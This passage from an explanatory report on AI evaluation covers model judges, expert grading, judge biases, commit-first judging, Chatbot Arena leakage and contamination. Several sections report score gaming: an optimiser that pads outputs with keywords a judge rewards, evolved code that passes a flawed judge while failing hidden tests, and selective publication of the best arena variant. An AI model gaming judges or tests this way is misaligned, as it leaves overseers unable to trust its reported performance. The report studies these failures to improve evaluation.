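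An evaluator can also give the judge a finished example. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same project. The main score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

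The professional's work sets a level of quality, so an agent can design a completely different building and still pass. A score measured against a professional's work has a clearer meaning than one from comparing two models, though the level depends on which professional did the job.

Reference answers also help model judges. In the Adobe study of live data questions, the judge agreed with experts less than chance would predict when it had no reference answer.

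### Grading by people who do the job

In expert review, someone who normally does the work assesses the output as they would a colleague's. Epoch AI has tried this on its own staff's tasks, first informally in *How close is AI to taking my job*. In February 2026, researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents parts of his job, and they failed all of them.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded this into a set of the group's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. They held the models to the standard they expect of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65%.

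In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the hand grading, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

A model can therefore satisfy most of a rubric and still produce work that the group would not accept from an employee. A report with sound data and a clear layout may be unusable because it misses the main finding, one of the weaknesses Hong found. The hand grading also revealed a difference between two models with equal benchmark ratings. However, the standard is one organisation's, and another employer might weigh the same faults differently.

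### How closely do model judges agree with people?

Expert review takes too long for most tests, so evaluators usually have a model do the judging and check a sample of its verdicts against people's. Huang and colleagues had two people score 72 parts of the agents' results, using the same rubrics and evidence as their judge, GPT-5.4. The judge agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other. Its average agreement with a person was 0.628 and theirs with each other was 0.642, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

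The judge did less well at deciding whether a web page supported a claim. On 90 such decisions, its agreement with people was 0.709, while the two people's agreement with each other was 0.810.

The information available to the judge also matters. Huang and colleagues graded the same 50 outputs five times with each of three designs: their full system, the rubric without the separate checks, and a single general prompt for all tasks.

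| Judge | Average score | Typical variation when judging again |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric plus separate checks | 50.1% | 1.4 points |
| Rubric alone | 66.7% | 2.6 points |
| One general prompt | 61.0% | 4.5 points |

The judges without separate checks gave higher scores, probably in part because they missed errors. When the researchers planted faults in the outputs, such as a wrong price or a slightly altered name, the full system caught 90.7% of them. The other two caught fewer faults in several categories.

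The percentage of verdicts on which a judge agrees with people can make the judge look better than it is. *Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges' verdicts with people's on whether an agent had completed each of 38 programming tasks. A judge based on GPT-4o, now an old model, matched people on 63% of the tasks. The researchers' own judge, which broke each task into a checklist and looked for evidence in the agent's log, matched on 74%. But the agent had succeeded on 28 of the 38 tasks, so a judge that always answered "yes" would also have matched on 74%.

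On another 42 tasks, half of them successes, the figures were 57% for the GPT-4o judge and 62% for the new one. This two-task difference could easily be chance.

### When the experts disagree

Agreement with people is a weaker test when the people disagree with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where no program can compute which proposal is better.

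Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read the proposals for each question. They first scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Researchers initially agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues credit both the discussions and the confidence filter, but the evidence that the discussions helped is weaker. Agreement among strongly confident judgements was already 59% before the discussions, and the rise to 68% is based on samples of 76 and 65 comparisons. Across all confidence levels, agreement after the discussions was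 49%.

The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. They took a separate researcher's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. Agreement was 83% when they used only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were just 50 such pairs.

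The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the others scored within the range expected from chance. Each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the results show that the models did worse than the experts but are too imprecise to rank most of the models.

The 77% applies only to pairs where one expert saw a clear difference, so it doesn't measure how well experts judge research proposals in general. On the unfiltered proposals, the experts agreed about as often as they would by chance. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the experts nor the models in *TASTE* had enough time. For every 15 proposals, the experts had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion, or ten minutes per proposal.

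### What sways a model judge

Baig and colleagues also found that some of the models' errors came from position bias, in which a judge's preference depends on which output comes first. Swapping the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. For example, a model that gave a proposal a 60% chance of being better when it came first could give it 35% when it came second.

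Evaluators usually deal with this by asking the judge twice, once in each order, and either averaging the answers or calling the pair a tie if the winner changes. Baig and colleagues averaged the answers. Either method removes a consistent preference for one position, but doesn't make an inconsistent judge a good one. Models whose answers changed more when the order changed also tended to score lower on the benchmark, even after averaging.

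Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although under the rubric judges were not supposed to focus on this. The effect was strongest when both proposals answered the same question. Claude Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs from different questions, but only about four of the 18 labels on pairs from the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

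Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work on Epoch's tasks. This bias matters most when a model judges a competition that includes itself. Changing the order of the outputs doesn't help, since a model may recognise its own style or share the assumptions behind the answer. An evaluator can use judges from several developers and compare their verdicts with people's, though the judges may still share some preferences.

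### Judges that write their own answer first

Bhonsle and colleagues found that their judge sometimes accepted wrong answers based on the agent's log. They had prevented the judge from solving the tasks itself, and concluded that it should. In commit-first judging, the judge first receives only the question and writes its own answer, which cannot be changed afterwards. The system then accepts an output only if it matches that answer.

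*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a judge using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with the output already in view, accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge committed to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%.

Gozel then examined the default judges in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Commit-first judging made sense for 24 of these judges, but none used it. Nine were instructed to work through the problem with the output in view, the approach that had done badly in the earlier experiment. The instruction contained traces of the same typing error in all nine, so developers had evidently copied it from a common source.

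To see what happens when developers use such a judge to improve a program, Gozel had Claude Sonnet 5 write solutions to short programming tasks. The model wrote eight solutions in each of 12 rounds, 96 in all, and the best two from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of each solution's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel separately ran hidden tests that had no effect on the selection.

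The table shows how many of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. Gozel ran each version twice.

| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging number ranges | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, a program has to merge ranges that overlap or touch. The faulty solutions also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which neither overlap nor touch. The judge found the line of code responsible, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. Having the judge commit to its own program first solved the problem because that program was correct.

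In the second task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted badly written durations. Commit-first judging then rewarded solutions that made the same mistake. In one of the two runs, the solutions ended up scoring 0.667 on the hidden tests, exactly the same as the judge's program, while their official score was 0.99.

Gozel suggests a precaution that takes little work: ask the judge to solve each task a few times and check its answers with the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the range task once in three attempts and never solved the duration task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the range task every time. Under ordinary judging, it was also much better at rejecting the faulty solutions, accepting only 4 of 96. A more capable model is therefore not always the better judge of a particular task.

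The precaution is not very precise, because a judge that solves a task once in three attempts could easily have committed to a wrong answer. The range task would then have looked like the duration task. The experiment also covers only four tasks, and on two of them the model wrote correct programs from the start, so no judge could have made a difference.

In commit-first judging, the judge model writes its own answer first, and that answer in effect becomes the answer key. This works only when the judge can tell whether two answers match. The shop's manager could accept many different sales summaries, so a judge would learn little from checking whether a summary matched its own.

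### The same work judged a month later

A judge's verdict can also depend on when the judging happens. Huang and colleagues saved one agent's results for all 77 tasks and judged them three times. The average score fell from 68.98% at first to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days, because the web pages behind the results had changed. For example, a bag that cost $70 in the first week might cost $85 in the fourth, and the page would then no longer support the agent's claim about the price.

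Random variation in the judge can hardly explain a fall of 7.6 points, because when the researchers judged another set of results five times on the same evidence, the average stayed between 85.52% and 86.26%. Some of the fall may come from pages that disappeared rather than facts that changed, since the judge marks a claim as unverified if it can't open the cited page.

The delay before judging matters less if it is the same for every model. Huang and colleagues reran three agents 30 days later and judged the new results promptly. Scores didn't fall consistently, and the agents kept their ranking. But if an evaluator judges one model's work the same day and another's a month later, the second model could lose several points because of the delay alone.

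An evaluator can avoid this by saving a copy of every cited page when the agent finishes. The score then shows whether the work was right when the agent delivered it. Huang and colleagues chose live pages because a recommendation based on an old price is less useful to someone acting on it now. Both measures are reasonable, but the evaluator has to choose one and report the judging date.

Model judges also change over time. Between Gozel's experiment and the paper's release, a new version of one of the eight frameworks changed three judging prompts. Evaluators who want to repeat a test therefore need to record the judge's model, prompt and software version.

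### Letting disputes change the key

Judging after the fact can also correct an answer key that people wrote beforehand. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* introduces audit-then-score, a method for testing systems that check facts in AI-written research reports.

The researchers first tried an ordinary answer key. Specialists with PhD-level training checked claims from reports in their own fields, and the researchers mixed in claims whose correct verdicts they already knew. The specialists got only 60.8% of these known claims right. Checking one claim could mean reading several long papers and working out what they implied together.

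Audit-then-score keeps the specialists' verdicts as a starting point and lets an AI system challenge them:

1. The system checks a claim and compares its verdict with the key.
2. If the two differ, the system has to submit evidence and a written explanation.
3. An auditor, who can be a human expert, compares this with the reasons behind the existing verdict.
4. If the system has the better case, the auditor changes the key.
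5. The researchers score the system against the revised key.

After four rounds, accuracy on the known claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. Amazon attributes this to the change of role, since an auditor compares two worked-out cases while an annotator starts with none. But the auditors also had evidence found by the AI system, and four rounds in which to correct mistakes. The figures don't show how much each of these three factors contributed.

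The method only examines claims on which the system and the key disagree. Suppose the key is wrong about ten claims, and the system gets eight of them right but makes the same mistake as the key on the other two. The audit can correct the eight, but nobody challenges the other two, so the system gets credit for both. Errors that a system shares with the key therefore go uncorrected, and they always favour that system. An auditor can reduce this bias by also checking a random sample of the verdicts on which the system and the key agree.

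A fluent explanation may also sway the auditor, as the link shown to the Mechanical Turk workers may have swayed them. Showing the auditor the reasons for the existing verdict helps, because the auditor then sees the arguments for both sides. It also helps to include claims whose correct verdicts are already known, to check whether the revisions are making the answer key better or worse.

Allowing challenges to the key based on each new system's answers also reduces the bias that affects pooling, because judges can examine unfamiliar answers instead of counting them as wrong. But the evaluator has to rescore every earlier system whenever the key changes. Otherwise a new system may score higher than an old one partly because it was scored against a more accurate key.

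## Does judging afterwards prevent leakage?

A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has written, which is the main argument for judging afterwards. When the shop's manager asks for a sales summary, the training data contains no reference summary to copy. On Chatbot Arena (now Arena), users supply the prompts and vote between replies from two unnamed models, so the questions aren't fixed in advance either.

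However, a developer doesn't need to know the verdict if they can predict it. A published rubric, highly rated replies, or old prompts that users will repeat may help them do so. The judge may also have stable preferences, and if it is a public model, the developer can discover them by asking it to rate many replies.

### How new are an arena's prompts?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using data on about two million comparisons. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received through the site between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the total by about 20%, and 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January. Most prompts were new each month, but a developer with one month's prompts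 could practise on some of the next month's test.

Developers did not have equal access to these prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 8.9% figure leaves out models like Llama, whose weights are public, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figures add up to 38.6% when those models are included, so the two sides nearly agree on the count.

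### What did training on arena data gain?

Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of arena data in the training mix. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
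|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a model judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show what a model would gain on the arena itself. This objection is fair, because although ArenaHard's rankings normally match the arena's closely, they may not do so for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

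Singh and colleagues took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted to the arena without improving more generally. This is weak evidence, because training on conversations would probably not raise a multiple-choice score even if it made the model better at many other conversations.

### The best of several equal models

Some developers also tested many versions of a model privately on the arena, then published the score of only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and ten from Google between January and March.

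Choosing the highest score inflates it even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose every variant has a true score of 1200, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of *N* variants then has an expected score of

1200 + 10 × *c*<sub>*N*</sub>,

where *c*<sub>*N*</sub> is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. The best of 27 would therefore score about 1220, although none of them is better than 1200.

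Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to LMArena twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from that error.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another. LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and calculated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives the same result if the random error is about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes.

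Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores vary as much as the random error does, with a standard deviation of 10 points each, the highest-scoring of 27 will score about 28 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is luck, which disappears when new users vote, and the other half is a real advantage. LMArena considers it a good thing when the arena helps developers find their best model.

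However, "best" here means best at winning votes. The arena's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the publicly released version separately.

### What has Arena changed?

Arena's paid evaluation service has since reached annualised revenue of $100 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Arena has also tightened its rules. Under an earlier version, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a score was provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and it stayed provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. Since at least April 2026, when the operators updated Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, provisional scoring has applied to any model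 tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants.

Fresh votes reduce the excess that luck adds to a selected score, but more slowly if the old votes still count. In that case, adding as many fresh votes as old ones only halves the excess.

According to the current version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena still gives them conversation data from these tests. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. The new rules therefore deal with lucky scores better than with practice on the arena's prompts.

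### When the judge's relative wrote the training data

A model can pick up a judge's preferences even when its developer is not trying to please the judge. Developers often train a small model, the student, on replies written by a stronger one, the teacher. If the teacher or a related model later judges the student, that judge may favour a style the student learned from the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

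They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two small models on each set of answers, then compared the resulting students in pairs on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with each teacher acting as a judge. For each student, they took its win rate under its own teacher and its average win rate under the two teachers in the comparison. The preference leakage score is

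(own teacher's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate,

averaged over the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%.

| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

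The effect was large in two of the three pairings. The scores near zero don't prove that GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 were fair, because two judges that favor the same style will agree about both students. A high score could also partly reflect differences in how the judges assess quality rather than bias, and the main experiment had no human verdicts to check this against.

Leakage was greater when the judge was more closely related to the teacher. For Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% when those teachers judged, 8.9% with judges from the same series and 2.8% with older related models such as GPT-3.5. The score also rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and no share was clearly safe. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

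The judges could not reliably identify their students' replies. But a simple classifier could tell the three groups of students apart 82.4% of the time, so the replies contained traces of their teachers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the replies in a different style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style therefore seems to account for much of the preference.

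### Does the effect appear in newer models?

A later check found no such effect. For *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, researchers trained two small models on data generated by Claude and compared how Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged them. If Claude favoured models trained on its output, the gap between the two judges' verdicts should have widened as the training set grew. No measure showed this pattern in both models. But the smallest training set already had 1,000 examples, so the check would have missed a bias that had fully developed by that point.

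Other studies test whether judges favour models from their own family, without tracing the training data. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared four families of older open models. They kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge, because a strong model can win often under a judge from its own family even if that judge is unbiased. Qwen's replies, for example, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. All four families did better under their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and the gap remained after the researchers accounted for human verdicts.

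Such a bias can exaggerate a model's lead without changing which model ranks first. On one part of *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 led by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but by only 8.2 and 5.0 points with two judges from other model families.

The bias is not universal. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), nine of 12 combinations of judge and model showed favouritism of 5 to 11 points, but GPT-4o-mini favoured its own replies and disfavoured those of an older GPT-4. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model, but a large preference for model-written text in general, which using a judge from another family would not remove.

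### Optimising for the judge

A developer who uses a judge's scores to improve a system may improve only the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a prompt after detecting which keywords earned higher scores from the judge. Every explanation then began with a standard passage full of those words, and the score rose even though the passage added no meaning.

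In an experiment with ranking models, a large model learned from one judge's labels and a smaller model learned from the large one. A second, independent judge rated the smaller model much higher than the large one. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) suggests that the large model had learned the first judge's quirks, while the smaller one lacked the capacity to copy them. If the first judge had also scored the final test, it could have given higher scores for those quirks.

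*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores can also transmit hidden traits to a student, even when nobody intended to reward those traits.

### When the judge is contaminated

A judge model may have memorised a reference answer. Suppose its training data included a page giving the shop's order count as 4,812. If the judge can't query the database, it may reject a summary that gives the correct current total of 6,350 and accept one that gives 4,812 from a model that memorised the same page. Judging afterwards then gives the same result as using an outdated answer key.

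The judge and the tested model can also share errors for other reasons, such as similar training data. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measured shared errors among 18 models from six families. If two models each have a 10% chance of failing a question and their errors are independent, both will fail it 1% of the time. The researchers looked for more joint failures than independent errors would produce, giving more weight to easy questions, and checked whether models chose the same wrong option.

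Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose errors resembled their own, with a correlation of about 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 0.45 on a separate mathematics test. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge shares 12 of its 20 errors but makes no others. The judge will give the model a score of 92. Adding more judges with the same 12 errors won't lower that score.

### Which countermeasure addresses which leak?

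| Countermeasure | Leak it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private prompts and rubrics | Practice on the test's questions and criteria | The judge's preferences |
| Judge unrelated to the tested model or its teacher | Preference leakage and family bias | Tastes and errors common to many models |
| Mixed panel | Quirks of a single judge | Tastes and errors that the panel shares |
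| Separate judge for the final test | Optimisation towards the training judge | Quirks that both judges share |
| Human spot checks | Errors and tastes common to model judges | People's own biases |

Private prompts protect least in an arena, because the site has to send every prompt to the models under test.

Choosing a judge unrelated to the model being tested requires knowing how developers trained that model. GPT-4o favoured Mistral models that had been trained on its outputs, even though they were built on a different company's model. Developers rarely disclose such training data. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained its own student model, so it could exclude judges from both the student's model family and the teacher's. It used judges from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, and trusted a finding only if it held under each judge alone.

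*CoEval* (2026) instead drops any judge made by the same company as the model being scored. This prevents direct favouritism, but different panels then score different models, and a model may gain because its panel has lost a strict judge. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A fixed panel unrelated to the tested models would avoid this problem, if the evaluator can find one.

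Judges in a panel can also have unequal votes. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that shared errors with the tested model or with each other, which raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote. The evaluator first needs questions with known answers to measure those shared errors.

Human verdicts can help to correct a judge as well as check it. Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students than wrongly rejected them, and found a difference of 17.8 points. Changing the judge's instructions didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

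Human reviewers should check the judge on cases that nobody used to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

People can have biases similar to a model judge's. When people voted partway through a conversation on Arena, models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded a correction that estimates this advantage and removes it from the scores.

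## How should an evaluator choose among the three timings?

No timing is best in every respect, so the choice depends on what the evaluator needs most. The table below compares five designs. Forecasts have their own column because their answers come from events rather than from a judge.

| | Stored key | Parameterised question | Behaviour check | Forecast | Judged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
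| Leak resistance | Low once public | High with fresh values and a secret seed | Low on published tasks | High | Medium |
| Correctness of the standard | Errors last until someone corrects the key | One faulty program spoils many questions | Tests can be too narrow or too weak | Rules can be vague | Depends on the judge |
| Repeatability | Exact | Exact with the same seed | Exact in a saved environment | None | Approximate |
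| Comparability over time | High until the key leaks | High if difficulty stays the same | High until solutions leak | Low without a shared baseline | Low unless one judge rescores everything |
| Cost per item | High to write, almost nothing to score | High per template, almost nothing per new question | High to write, low to run | Low to write, but weeks of waiting | Low to write, high to judge |
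| Range of tasks | Questions with one known answer | Questions with exact rules | Programs and actions with visible effects | Events with a public outcome | Almost any |

Repeatability conflicts with leak resistance, because a laboratory can rerun a test exactly only if the questions and answers still exist, and as long as they exist they can leak. For parameterised questions, a secret seed eases this conflict until the evaluator publishes the seed.

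The cheapest design depends on how many models the evaluator will test. Suppose 500 questions with checked answers cost $20,000 to write and nothing to score, while 500 open-ended tasks cost $5,000 to write and $3 per output to judge, or $1,500 per model. The two designs cost the same for ten models. If the answer key leaks after five models, the judged test would have been cheaper, at $12,500.

### Why more questions don't rescue a leaked test

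Evaluators usually make a score more precise by adding questions, which reduces random error but doesn't remove the effect of a leak. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument mathematically. The benchmark measures whether a model declines to answer when its source documents are flawed, for example when they give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. Language models create the test items by altering answerable questions in one of 176 ways.

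Write Δ for the shift, the largest gap that opens up between what the fixed test measures and what the evaluator wants to measure. Write *ε* for the error that the evaluator will tolerate, and *n* for the number of items. If Δ is larger than *ε*, the chance that the fixed test misses by more than *ε* is at least

1 − 2e<sup>−2*n*(Δ − *ε*)²</sup>.

Suppose contamination shifts a score by 0.10, or ten percentage points, and the evaluator tolerates an error of 0.05. With 1,000 items, the exponent is −2 × 1,000 × 0.05² = −5, so the chance of failure is at least 98.7%. With 500 items it is at least 83.6%, and with 2,000 it is at least 99.99%. If a model can really solve 70% of such questions but a leak has raised its expected score to 80%, a longer test only brings the result closer to 80%.

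With *m* fresh items, the chance of missing by more than *ε* in one round of testing is at most

2e<sup>−2*mε*²</sup>.

For 1,000 items and the same tolerance, that is about 1.3%. Over 12 rounds, the chance of at least one such miss is at most 16%.

In the proof, the shift is a change in which questions matter, not memorisation of particular items. The same arithmetic applies to memorised items if the leak raises the average chance of success by 0.10 and results on different items are independent. The arithmetic applies only to a model's absolute score, since a leak that raised every model's score equally would not change their ranking.

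The result for fresh items assumes that each batch is an independent random sample of the questions that matter, and so has no shift. That assumption fails if a developer has trained the model on the generator's patterns, the new questions are harder than intended, or some of them are faulty. In Muhamed and colleagues' check, an expert accepted 93.1% of sampled items based on a single document, but only 88.3% of those based on several. A perfect model that failed every faulty item in the second group would score 0.88 instead of 1, a shift more than twice the tolerance in the example. Generating more items of the same quality would then make an error beyond the tolerance more certain, as it does for a leaked test.

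### What makes a changing test good?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, propose six criteria for dynamic benchmarks, which change their items to avoid contamination:

- Correctness is how well the generated answers match those of a reliable authority, such as an expert.
- Scalability is the number of new items produced per original item and per unit of cost.
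- Collision is the overlap between two independently generated versions of the test, which should be small.
- Stability of complexity means that difficulty varies little from version to version.
- Diversity is how much the new versions differ from the original and from one another.
- Interpretability is how easily people can follow, and therefore check, the way the method makes an item.

The collision rate rises with the size of the test. The apple question's template allows 4,851 pairs of numbers, so two random sets of 100 different pairs will share about two pairs on average, a collision rate of 2%. Two sets of 1,000 will share about 206, a rate of 21%.

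The formula for stability measures only how much difficulty varies between versions, so a generator gets a perfect result if all its versions are equally hard, even if they are all much harder than the original. An evaluator who wants to detect contamination by comparing old and new items also has to check whether they are equally hard, which was the main uncertainty in VeRA's results on AIME.

Chen and colleagues rated 22 dynamic benchmarks and found that existing designs did not fully meet the criteria. The five that rely on recent material earned no credit for diversity. The seven that language models generated earned none for interpretability, because people can't easily trace how a model arrived at a question.

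### When a fixed test is the better choice

In *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) survey 242 studies of AI systems that fix software problems. They recommend fixed benchmarks for comparing methods under a stable procedure, and dynamic ones for assessing the newest models, where contamination is the main concern. They argue that dynamic benchmarks are hard to sustain because continually building and checking new tasks by hand takes too many resources, and the quality of automatically built tasks is hard to guarantee.

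A fixed test works best when the methods under comparison use the same model, because both can then draw on the same memorized answers. Jiang and colleagues compare costs and scores only between methods that share a model. In one such comparison, Agentless, which follows fixed steps, solved more tasks than MASAI, whose agents choose their own steps, and cost about a third as much.

A leak can still shrink the measured difference between two methods that use the same model. Suppose one method would solve 50% of the tasks without the leak and the other 60%, but the model has memorized the solutions to 40% of the tasks, and both methods pass those. If the memorized tasks are no easier or harder than the rest, the methods score 70% and 76%, six points apart instead of ten.

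### Four questions, in order

The evaluator should first write down what the test is meant to measure, then go through these questions and stop at the first yes:

1. Can code compute the answer? If so, use a template with fresh values or a query on current data.
2. Can code check the result? If so, run tests on the program or inspect what the agent changed.
3. Will the world settle it? If so, record a forecast and wait for the outcome.
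4. Must someone judge? If experts can agree on one answer beforehand, such as a diagnosis, they can judge once and put it in a private key. If many different outputs could be good, someone has to judge each one.

The order puts methods that need less human judgement per output first. But a yes counts only if the task still measures what the evaluator wrote down. Code can count the words in the shop's sales summary, but the manager wants to know whether the summary is useful.

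For a mathematics test, code can compute the answers to most school problems and many competition problems. The evaluator writes templates and draws the values from a secret seed on the day of the test. By Muhamed and colleagues' formula, 738 independent items are enough to keep the random error within five points with 95% confidence. These items need to come from many templates, because a model that misunderstands one template will fail every version of it. Code can also check a proof if the model writes it in Lean. Problems that work only with their original numbers can go into a private key.

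**An agent working on live data.** Suppose the shop wants an agent that answers questions about orders and cancels unpaid ones. The evaluator gets the correct answers to the questions by querying a snapshot of the database, and gives every model tested in the same round an identical copy. A script grades the cancellations by checking the final state of the database. The evaluator also changes the cancellation rule each round, for example from orders unpaid for thirty days to orders above €200 unpaid for ten days, so that a cancellation script from an earlier round won't work.

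Suppose the model has to write a research report advising the shop on whether to open a second warehouse. The evaluator can check each part of the report differently. Code can recompute the totals and growth rates. The evaluator can score a forecast of the number of orders by the end of June in July. A judge can compare the cited claims with saved copies of the web pages. But deciding whether the evidence supports the recommendation requires an expert, or a model judge that the evaluator has checked against experts. The evaluator should report these results separately, because correct arithmetic doesn't make up for bad advice.

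### Keeping a fixed set and adding fresh items

An evaluator who needs both comparability and leak resistance can run two sets of items. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) suggests this for computer security agents, with a stable set for comparison over time and a live set drawn from recently disclosed vulnerabilities and current competitions. The paper likens a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. Testing only on live systems would sacrifice comparability and could damage systems in use.

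An evaluator with both a fixed set and a fresh one can also detect inflation by testing an older model that can't have seen either. Suppose the older model scores 60% on the fixed set and 58% on the fresh one, which suggests that the fresh items are slightly harder. If a new model scores 80% and 70%, difficulty may explain two points of its ten-point gap, and the other eight may be inflation.

With 500 items in each set, the standard error of that estimate is about four points if the models' results are independent, so even an estimate of eight points is borderline evidence of a leak. The calculation also assumes that the harder items lower both models' scores by the same number of points. An evaluator who wants to detect smaller leaks needs larger sets or several older models.

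### Checking with code, then judging

Code checks and judging measure different things, so work that passes the first may fail the second. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers (the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts) review 296 AI-written changes. Their approval rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench scores.

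That figure already allows for some inconsistency among the judges. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%.

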